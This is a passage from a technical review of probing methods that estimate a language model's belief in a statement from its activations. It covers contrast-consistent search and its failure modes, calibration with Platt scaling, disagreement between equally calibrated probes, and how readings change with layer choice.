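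A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. For any trained probe and any set of questions, replacing both outputs for each question with 1 minus their value leaves the corrected loss of each pair unchanged, as in the swap above. The swap can therefore be made for one question at a time, so the reading for Paris can go from 0.85 to 0.15 while the reading for Dortmund stays the same.

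Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. The first limit matters little for small training sets, since a linear probe can fit almost any labelling when the activation space has more dimensions than there are activations in the training set. Normalisation requires only that the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average score, which is possible for any feature that divides the questions into two groups. Experiments are needed to find out which of these solutions a probe reaches, because that depends on how training proceeds.

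### Probes that found something else

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and on two versions of the 11-billion-parameter model T5. They trained 50 probes per setting from different random starting weights and reported all of them. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. In a modified version, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the reviews and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and a substantial number of CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also picked up the added word: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means clustering.

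A plain detector for "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same added word and would get the same number. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a probe can still detect the added word through a combined feature, in which the model represents the answer word differently depending on the word that follows. Suppose that, along some direction, "positive" and "negative" texts score +3 and −3 when they end in "Banana", but +1 and −1 when they end in "Shed". The averages over the whole dataset are +2 and −2. After normalisation, the "Banana" pairs score +1 and −1, and the "Shed" pairs score −1 and +1. The two texts in every pair now have opposite scores, and which text scores higher depends only on the added word. A probe along this direction can reach a loss close to zero.

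In another experiment, which used a more natural distraction, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a fictional expert, Alice. Most unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may track a belief that the model attributes to Alice, but as Farquhar and colleagues note, they could simply detect whether the word at the end of the text matches the word in Alice's opinion.

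In a third experiment, the probes had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer and the rest predicted the right one. The probes were trained on the same activations with the same loss, and differed only in their random starting weights.

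The size of these effects varies between models. With the instruction-tuned version of T5, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes clearly followed it. Laurito and colleagues found that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, although most still did no better than chance on the reviews. They could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models.

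There is also evidence that CCS probes can respond to meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models, using pairs of one harmful and one safe statement about sensitive subjects. In one dataset, the two statements differed only by a negation such as "not". In a second, many pairs were worded independently. A control dataset replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". To measure whether a probe accepts both statements of a pair, they defined a contradiction index:

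p(safe, "Yes") × p(harmful, "Yes") + p(safe, "No") × p(harmful, "No").

If the safe statement gets 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one gets 0.14 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. In the larger models, the index differed by 0.073 on average between the two ordinary datasets, but by 0.322 between the "not" dataset and the control. A second measure, of whether a probe treats accepting one statement like rejecting its opposite, differed by 0.030 and 0.274 in the same two comparisons. A probe that responded only to sentence structure should not have reacted so strongly to "ttt".

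This is some reassurance about wording, but it doesn't show that the probes detect truth. A safe statement is usually also the one that most people approve of, so a probe for social approval could produce the same pattern. The index also barely detects the swap, since a probe that consistently favours the harmful statements gets a low value too. Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten training runs, which hides any differences between random starts.

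### Different random starts

Schouten and Bloem (2025) measured those differences in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They trained CCS probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, taken either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table shows the accuracy of the worst, median and best probe for some of the datasets.

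| Dataset and token position | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities, answer | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews (IMDb), answer | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), answer | 49% | 86% | 90% |
| Entailment (ent_bank), full stop | 48% | 93% | 94% |
| Cause and effect (COPA), answer | 51% | 55% | 68% |
| Entailment (RTE), answer | 46% | 50% | 61% |

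On simple facts the starting weights make no difference, but on SNLI they can determine whether the probe is good or useless. These ranges are not very reliable. For ent_bank at the answer word, the paper gives a mean accuracy of 79% in one place and a range of 84% to 87% in another, so the figures probably come from different sets of runs.

Schouten and Bloem then trained probes with only one of the two losses. On the statements about cities, the confidence loss alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 70%. They had expected the confidence loss only to rule out the answer 0.5, but it also pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because outputs far from 0.5 require large scores. With the consistency loss alone, the probe tends to settle on directions along which the activations hardly vary, so the two scores in a pair cancel out only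 because both are near zero. Favouring directions with large variation helps when truth is the most prominent difference within pairs, but it also accounts for the probes that learned "Banana" and "Shed".

Accuracy alone understates how much the solutions differ. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, compared the directions themselves by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also designed a similar loss. Let d be the difference between the two scores in a pair and m their sum, with the weight vector held at length 1. Their loss is

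λ × (average of m²) − (1 − λ) × (average of d²),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that they set with the help of labels. Like CCS, it favours pairs with large and opposite scores. The averages in the table cover five datasets and four sets of activations.

| Probe | Cosine similarity with CCS directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CCS from different random starts | 0.78 | 71.1% |
| New loss, λ set to imitate CCS | 0.63 | 71.8% |
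| New loss, λ set for accuracy | 0.38 | 75.6% |
| PCA on the differences within pairs | 0.17 | 73.1% |

A cosine similarity of 0.63 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would almost never be this close, so the new loss captures much of what CCS looks for. But CCS directions are about 39 degrees apart on average, and PCA reaches a slightly higher accuracy with a direction about 80 degrees away. Fry and colleagues conclude that the success of CCS comes mainly from the contrast pairs and much less from the particular loss.

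Directions this far apart can still give similar answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. But Fry and colleagues doubt that CCS outputs are probabilities. On a set of reading questions, they applied CCS separately to the encoder and decoder of the same model. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

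### A solution without random starts

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training procedure with a formula that has an exact solution. For a direction of length 1, let s₊ and s₋ be the normalised scores of the two texts in a pair. Their method, difference-relative contrast (DRC), finds the direction that minimises

Σ (s₊ + s₋)² − Σ (s₊² + s₋²) = 2 Σ s₊s₋.

The product s₊s₋ is negative when the two scores have opposite signs, and it becomes more negative as their magnitudes grow. The best direction is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the activations, and standard software computes it without a random start. Schouten and Bloem show that DRC is closely related to contrast-consistent reflection, an earlier variant by Schouten and other colleagues. Where CCS was reliable, DRC matched its accuracy almost exactly. Elsewhere, DRC's accuracy usually fell between those of the worst and best CCS probes,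 such as 82% on SNLI at the answer word.

The formula gives the same result every time, but that result isn't the only reasonable one. Reversing the direction changes the sign of both scores and leaves their product unchanged, so the formula still doesn't determine which sign means true. The choice of formula also affects the result. Schouten and Bloem tested a version that divides the first sum by the second instead of subtracting the second from the first. On SNLI at the answer word, it reached 73%, nine points below DRC. Subtraction favours pairs with scores of 3 and −3 over pairs with 0.1 and −0.1, while the ratio is 0 for both. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, many directions give exactly opposite scores in every pair. All of them have a ratio of 0, so the ratio alone can't determine which one to use.

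DRC makes the ambiguity easier to see. It returns a series of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. For a set of Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. The eigenvalues were more spread out for SNLI and, in general, for the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

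On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. COPA asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as what someone did after a man cut in front of them in a queue. The first direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant ("I smiled at him" against "I confronted him"). The second picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS probes. So the activations contained information about which answer was right, but the strongest contrast in the pairs was pleasantness. Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and use the labels to work out what each direction tracked.

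### What the repairs can fix

Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. This discards runs that stopped at a poor solution, but it can't separate solutions with the same loss, such as a probe and its reverse. If probes could track either of two features, the rule selects the one that fits the loss better. That may be the more prominent feature instead of truth, because the confidence loss rewards large scores. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, the rule would have selected a probe of one of the two kinds, but its low loss would not have shown that its answers were right.

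Laurito and colleagues address distracting features with cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth should largely cancel out, because one text is true and the other false, while anything the texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. They then cluster the averages and normalise separately within each cluster.

In the earlier example, the "Banana" pairs scored +3 and −3, and the "Shed" pairs scored +1 and −1. Subtracting each cluster's averages leaves 0 for every text, so the combined feature disappears. The truth feature remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

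The method worked well against the distractions for which Laurito and colleagues designed it. These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B:

| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Supervised logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Common claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
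| Common claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

In the last test, the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the prompt with or without cluster normalisation. They state that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of what a simulated character knows.

After cluster normalisation, swapping true and false in a probe's output still doesn't change the loss, and the probe still starts from random weights. Normalisation also can't remove a feature that differs between the two texts of a pair, such as the pleasantness of the answers in COPA. Such a feature cancels out of the average, as truth does, so subtracting the average leaves it in. In a cluster of company texts, Alice, who dislikes companies, always gives the wrong answer, so her answer divides the pairs exactly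 as truth does, with the labels reversed. Normalising that cluster removes neither, and the loss is the same for a probe that follows the truth throughout and one that switches to Alice's answer whenever the topic is a company.

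## Turning a probe's score into a probability

If researchers have settled on one direction and know which end of it means true, they can score each statement and rank the statements by score. The probabilities also depend on the length of the weight vector and on the bias, which the direction doesn't determine.

### Weight length and confidence

Take three statements with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0. Multiplying the weights by a constant gives these outputs:

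| Weights multiplied by | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The statements have the same order in every row, and each stays on the same side of 0.5, so all three probes have identical accuracy and AUROC. But a credence of 0.95 would justify paying much more for a bet than a credence of 0.57 would.

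Logistic regression chooses a length for the weights during training, but the data don't determine that length if a boundary can separate the true training statements from the false ones perfectly. Without a penalty on the weights, scaling up the weights and bias of such a boundary always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. For example, a statement with a score of 1 on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.31 to the loss. Multiplying the weights and bias by 3 cuts this to 0.049, and multiplying them by 10 cuts it to 0.00005. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, point out that the outputs then end up close to 0 or 1. Without a penalty, the software returns finite weights only because it stops after some number of steps.

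Perfect separation can occur even when statements outnumber dimensions. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) finds that, for one kind of random data with noisy labels, it occurs when there are fewer than about 2.4 training examples per dimension. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is about 9,800 statements, more than six times the size of the largest affirmative set that Bürger and colleagues used.

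A penalty on the length gives the loss a minimum, but the probe's confidence then depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the training set has one statement of each kind. With the loss from the section on supervised probes, the best weight satisfies w(1 + e^w) = 2C. Setting C to 0.35, 1.86 or 31.6 gives weights of about 0.3, 1 and 3, so the probe assigns the true statement a probability of 0.57, 0.73 or 0.95. All three probes classify the training data perfectly. Confidence also depends on the size of the training set. With a hundred copies of each statement and C still at 1.86, the weight rises to 4.4 and the true statement's probability to 0.99.

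Researchers often try several strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out statements, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does with its probes. This helps with confidence only if the selection metric is sensitive to confidence. If researchers select by accuracy, many strengths may tie, and Bai and colleagues warn that the best strength for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

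More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bai and colleagues proved that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even when the data fit its assumptions exactly and examples far outnumber dimensions. When such a classifier outputs 0.9, fewer than 90% of the cases are positive, and the gap is roughly proportional to the ratio of dimensions to examples. More flexible probes seem to do worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using five open models and 600 training examples per subject area. Logistic regression was the best calibrated, and small neural networks had much larger calibration errors in every area.

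### Platt scaling

The usual remedy keeps the direction and fits the scale afterwards, on labelled statements that the probe did not see in training. Platt scaling replaces the score s with

p = σ(As + B),

choosing A and B to make the labels of these calibration statements as probable as possible. If A is positive, the order of the statements does not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a simpler method, temperature scaling, as the special case in which B is 0.

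Platt scaling removes the arbitrary choice of length. If someone triples a probe's weights, the fitted A is a third as large and every statement gets the same probability as before, so the three rows of the table above would give the same probabilities.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained logistic regression probes with C = 1 on four open models, using right and wrong answers to 400 medical exam questions. They tested the probes on new questions, each written in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The average AUROC was about 0.78 in the textbook style.

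They judged the probabilities by their expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted the statements into ten bins by probability, took the gap between the average probability and the share of true statements in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of statements in its bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and by convention a value below 0.05 is good.

| Probabilities from | Average ECE over four models and four styles |
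|---|---|
| The probe as trained | 0.341 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.234 |
| Platt scaling | 0.135 |

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function instead of a sigmoid. It can correct more kinds of error than Platt scaling but needs more data, and Mishra and colleagues think it overfitted here.

The large raw error is unsurprising, since a probe can perfectly separate 800 training statements when each activation has thousands of numbers. The ECE of 0.135 that remains after Platt scaling may be mostly noise. Each final test used about 100 statements, and if these were spread evenly over the ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of roughly 0.1. A test this small can't show whether Platt scaling worked well or only moderately well.

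### The share of true statements

Platt scaling replaces one dependence with another, because A and B depend on which statements are in the calibration set. Suppose a score of 1 is e (about 2.7) times as common among true statements as among false ones, and more generally that a score of s is e^s times as common. By Bayes' theorem, if a share π of the calibration statements are true, a statement with score s is true with probability

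p = σ(s + log(π / (1 − π))).

Platt scaling on a large calibration set therefore gives A = 1 and a shift B equal to the second term. B depends only on the mix of statements the researchers collected, not on the model.

| Share of true statements in the calibration set | Probability at score 1 | Probability at score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 37% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
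| 90% | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Each row is calibrated for its own set. At a share of 90%, even a statement whose score points towards false gets 0.77.

Researchers usually make half the statements true, as Mishra and colleagues did, because this makes accuracy easy to interpret. A probability of 0.73 from such a probe means that 73% of statements with this score are true in a collection where half the statements are true. If someone uses the probe to check a model's answers, and only 37% of those are right, the same score should correspond to a probability of 0.61.

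A model's credence in a statement can't depend on which other sentences a researcher has collected, because the activation doesn't depend on them. For example, the activation for "The city of Paris is in France." is the same whatever else is in the dataset. A reasonable person does take into account how often claims of a certain kind are true, but for a model the relevant background rate would be its own estimate, not the proportion of true statements in the researcher's dataset.

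There is also no obvious set to calibrate on. The Paris sentence is a statement about geography, a statement about a capital, and a short affirmative sentence, and statements with the same score may be true at different rates in each group. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits a separate Platt scaling for each cluster of similar cases, because a single scaling assumes that the errors are the same everywhere. This can improve calibration within clusters, but the probability for a given score may then depend on the choice of clusters.

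### A probe and a stated confidence

A model can also state a probability in words, which can be compared with a probe's. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) makes this comparison for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. For each question, the model reads background material, usually including news articles, reasons in text, and then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

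The probe reads activations from layer 21 of 36. It summarises how the activations at all tokens up to the end of the reasoning vary together, and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The probes discussed so far instead classify a given statement as true or false. The test covered 302 questions with ten answers each.

| Source of the probability | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-21 probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |
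| Stated by the model | 0.758 | 0.093 |

The probe and the model's own probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the probe's probabilities are much closer to the actual success rates. Of the answers to which the model gave a probability of about 0.93, 70% were right, and of those at about 0.75, only 44% were. The probe's advantage was smaller on two sets of questions unlike its training data. Its expected calibration error was 0.064 against the model's 0.089 on sports news, and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera news.

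Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but their result is also consistent with a model whose credences are themselves overconfident. The probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the success rate. If 70% of a group of answers were right, a well-trained probe would return 0.70 for that group whether the model's credence in them was 0.93, or it was 0.70 and only the model's words were overconfident.

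The forecasting test also compares a probe fitted to outcomes with stated probabilities that had not been recalibrated. Replacing a stated 0.93 with 0.70 and a stated 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of the error without using activations. Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate stated confidence in a separate test on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state its confidence accurately. There the probe ranked answers better than the best alternative (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but the recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

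The confidence also depends on the probe's design. Their probes that used attention to combine the tokens ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident, although they read the same model's activations and were trained on the same labels.

Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles from the prompts or added misleading ones, then compared the changes in the model's stated forecast with the changes in the output of an attention probe at layer 20. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. This suggests that the probe tracks something related to the forecast, but not that its level is right, because rescaling the probe's output or adding a constant to it would not change the direction of any movement.

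### Two calibrated probes that disagree

Even if researchers agreed on a calibration set, calibration would not determine a unique probability for each statement. Suppose a large collection of statements divides into four equal groups, according to whether the names in a statement are familiar and whether its wording is typical of reference books. Of two probes that read the activations, one detects only familiar names and the other only reference-book wording.

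| Group | Share true | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First feature only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second feature only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neither feature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first probe can't distinguish the top two groups, so it gives both 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. It gives the bottom two groups their average, 0.3. Exactly 70% of the statements it scores 0.7 are true, as are 30% of those it scores 0.3, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second probe is calibrated for the same reason. Both have an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.70.

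But on half the statements, one probe gives 0.7 and the other 0.3. Platt scaling cannot help us choose between them because both are already calibrated, and they score equally on every overall measure.

Statisticians have studied this situation outside language models. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) use "predictive multiplicity" to mean that models with almost equal performance make conflicting predictions for the same cases. In a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction could change depending on which model within that 1% margin was chosen.

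They also proved a limit on this kind of conflict. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, so two classifiers with the same error rate can disagree at most twice as often as each is wrong. The probes in the example are each wrong on 30% of statements, so they could disagree on up to 60%, and they disagree on 50%. Two probes that are each right on 98% of simple factual statements can disagree on at most 4%. So multiplicity is a small problem for statements like the one about Paris, but a large one for the uncertain statements where a credence would be most useful.

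The limit applies only to yes-or-no answers. At a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 count as agreement, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as conflict. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) therefore measures the spread of the probabilities. For two classes, its measure runs from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to 2, when one model is certain of "true" and another is certain of "false". Two probes that give 0.7 and 0.3 score about 1.09, and two that give 0.55 and 0.45 score about 1.005, although the probes in each pair give opposite yes-or-no answers.

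Recalibrating every model can increase disagreement among them. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, tested sets of similarly good models on nine credit-risk datasets. When the models were badly calibrated, recalibration made their decisions agree more. When they were already well calibrated, it could raise calibration error and disagreement, especially with flexible methods such as isotonic regression, because it fitted noise in the calibration data. These were lending models, but small calibration sets are also common in research on probes.

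### Reconciling the two probes

The disagreement between the probes is itself useful information. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved that if two models differ substantially on many cases, the data can show that at least one of them is wrong and how to improve it. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Collect the cases where the models differ by more than a chosen amount ε, and separate those where the first model is higher from those where the second is.
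2. In each of these two sets, compare each model's average prediction with the actual share of positive outcomes. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/2.
3. Shift that model's predictions on the set until their average matches the actual share.

The shift lowers the model's average squared error (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0) by the set's share of all cases times the square of the shift. If the models differ on a share α of all cases, the larger set contains at least half of them, so some shift lowers the error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. Each repetition lowers the error by at least this much while the models still differ on that large a share. Because the error can't fall below 0, the process has to stop, and it stops only when the models agree on almost all cases.

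In the four-group example, let ε be 0.1. Among statements with only the first feature, the probes give 0.7 and 0.3, and 50% of the statements are true. Shifting the first probe to 0.5 on this group lowers its overall squared error from 0.21 to 0.20. The second probe still differs from the first by 0.2, which is more than ε, so it moves to 0.5 as well. The same happens in the group with only the second feature. Both probes now give 0.5 to every statement on which they disagreed, and both have an overall squared error of 0.19.

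Reconciliation needs relatively few labelled statements. Roth and colleagues show that the required number does not grow with the complexity of the models or the number of dimensions, which is useful for activations with thousands of dimensions. The guarantee covers almost all cases, so two reconciled probes could still disagree about a particular sentence.

Roth and colleagues sum up the result as "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". In the example, both probes still give 0.7 to statements with both features, although 90% of these are true. Because the probes agreed on these statements from the start, the procedure never examined them. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, note that reconciliation can't correct an error that all the models share. They add a step that compares each model's predictions with the known outcomes of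 similar cases, which could move the 0.7 towards 0.9.

If both features are readable from the same activation, a single linear probe can use both, without any need for reconciliation. With a weight of 2.2 on each feature and a bias of −2.2, it gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the exact share in each group. Roth and colleagues likewise attribute multiplicity to restricting the models that someone is willing to consider.

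But the figure of 0.5 still depends on the two features. A third feature might split the middle groups into statements that are always true and statements that are always false. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with rain. If it rains on half of all days without any pattern, we can't tell from the outcomes whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether each day's weather was fixed in advance. Philosophers call a related difficulty the reference class problem. For example, a person's estimated risk of dying within a year may change depending on whether she is grouped with people of her age, her weight or her occupation. Someone might also describe the belief by the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of a single number.

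Whichever features a probe uses, the reconciled 0.5 estimates how often statements with those features are true, which could differ from the model's credence. Suppose a popular misconception leads the model to believe the false half of the statements in the middle groups, so that it has a credence of 0.9 in every statement there. Calibration and reconciliation would still lead to 0.5, because half of the statements are false. An accurate readout of the model's credence would return 0.9 for these statements, and its calibration error on them would be 0.4.

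## How the reading changes with layer and token position

A probe reads activations from one layer at one token position. Moving it to another layer or token changes its input, so researchers can get different values for the same sentence even after fixing the probe family, training statements and scaling.

### What each layer adds

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's activation at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the attention mechanisms and small neural networks up to that layer. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the activation at layer 10 plus whatever layers 11 to 20 added, and those additions may cancel part of the layer-10 activation.

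Later layers also have more information to use. At layer 1, attention at the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France." can use only the initial vectors of the other words, and the initial vector for "Paris" is the same in every sentence. By layer 15, earlier layers may have added facts about Paris to the vector over "Paris". They may also have compared the city with the country and added the result to the vector over "France".

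A model can encode the truth of a claim at one token and then copy it to another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Some of the multi-layer models encoded the truth of the first pair at the first attribute, then copied it to the second subject before predicting the second attribute. Others encoded it directly at the second subject. The best token position for reading the truth encoding can therefore depend on the layer and the training run.

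### Truth and polarity in Llama-3.1-8B

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always using the activations at the last token. They used nine kinds of statement. Six were about cities: single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts joined by "and", and three kinds of counting claim, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The other three were equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

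Probes trained on single facts rank negated facts backwards at layers 4 to 10. To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions, the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-dependent direction t_P. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of this variance and t_G only about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P's share was shrinking. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a general property of truth in language models.

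The table shows how this transition can change a reading. The numbers are illustrative, but the ratio of the squared lengths in the first two rows matches the ratio of the measured shares. In this example, t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the topic average is subtracted from the activations, and the probe's weights are t_G + t_P, the direction produced by training on affirmative statements. A true affirmative statement scores |t_G|² + |t_P|², and a true negated one scores |t_G|² − |t_P|².

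| Depth | Squared length of t_G | Squared length of t_P | "The city of Paris is in France." | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Transition | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Later | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both sentences are true. The first gets 0.92 at every depth, so a test on affirmative statements alone would find no difference between the layers. The second appears false at shallower layers and true at deeper ones.

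For these sentences, t_P tracks whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so the early value of 0.20 makes sense and need not mean that the model treats the negated sentence as false at that depth. The later layers then have to take "not" into account.

The reversal needs both an early layer and a training set without negations. With weights equal to t_G alone, the negated sentence would get 0.62, 0.77 and 0.88 at the three depths, all correctly above 0.5. Poulis and colleagues say that the model has not yet computed the truth direction in the early layers, but t_G's share of 0.1 at layer 7 suggests that a weak version already exists there.

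The depth at which probes begin to work also depends on the kind of statement. Probes for single facts, negations, joined facts and counts over two cities, which the model can check as two separate facts, did well from early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for counts over longer lists only started to work much later. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on those equations. At layer 25, a probe trained on them had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single, negated and joined city facts. Counting became hard once the list had three cities, and with five, the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.82.

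For the simpler city statements, probe directions differed widely among early layers but were similar among late layers. Poulis and colleagues see this as convergence on a stable truth direction. The convergence was weaker for arithmetic and longer counts. Their harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the pattern. They tested only four models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters.

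They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which can mislead. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on different kinds of statement. Cosine similarity between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's statements, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It works better because the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, and differences between two probe directions outside those hardly affect the scores. Two layers' directions could therefore have low cosine similarity and still give nearly the same readings. The reversed ranking of negated facts is stronger evidence that early and late readings differ.

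### Rules for choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to choose the layer where the probe does best on held-out statements. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 14 on simple statements and their negations, and at layer 16 on a harder set that included claims joined by "and" or "or". The chosen layer therefore depends on the test statements.

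Probes at several layers often perform almost equally well. In *DePass* (2025), probe accuracy rose with depth and often exceeded 90% across the middle-to-late layers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau in probe performance across the upper-middle layers of two Qwen models, although its probes detect reasoning errors, not false statements. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at 44% of the depth before running any probes. In all three of their models, that layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

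Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues instead choose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

R = (|μ₊ − μ|² + |μ₋ − μ|²) / (V₊ + V₋).

Here μ is the average activation of all statements, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances among the true and among the false ones. The ratio is high when the true and false averages are far apart compared with the spread around them. Computing it doesn't require training a probe, but it includes variation in every direction, including ones a probe would ignore. A layer can therefore have a low ratio and still support an accurate probe. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' truth direction captured 17% of the variance for single city facts and 1% for one-operation equations, although the activations separated true from false in both cases. They also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. In Llama-2-7B,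 Bao and colleagues found a clear peak for only one topic out of six, Spanish–English translation.

Ying and colleagues train a probe on one kind of truth, test it on the others, and choose the layer with the best average AUROC. The table compares the layers these rules select.

| Rule | Model | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance ratio | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 |
| Best accuracy, simple statements | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 |
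| Best accuracy, harder statements | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 |
| Highest variance ratio | Llama-3.1-70B | 33 |
| Best AUROC across domains | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 |

The two 70-billion-parameter models have 80 layers, so all the rules choose a layer between about a third and halfway through the model. The exact match at layer 33 is partly luck, because Ying and colleagues stored activations only at every fifth layer of their model.

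In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rules give layers up to four apart. This matters because t_G becomes stronger than t_P between layers 12 and 16. In the illustrative table, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives the negated sentence 0.50 when the two directions are equally strong, as at layer 12, and 0.83 once t_G dominates.

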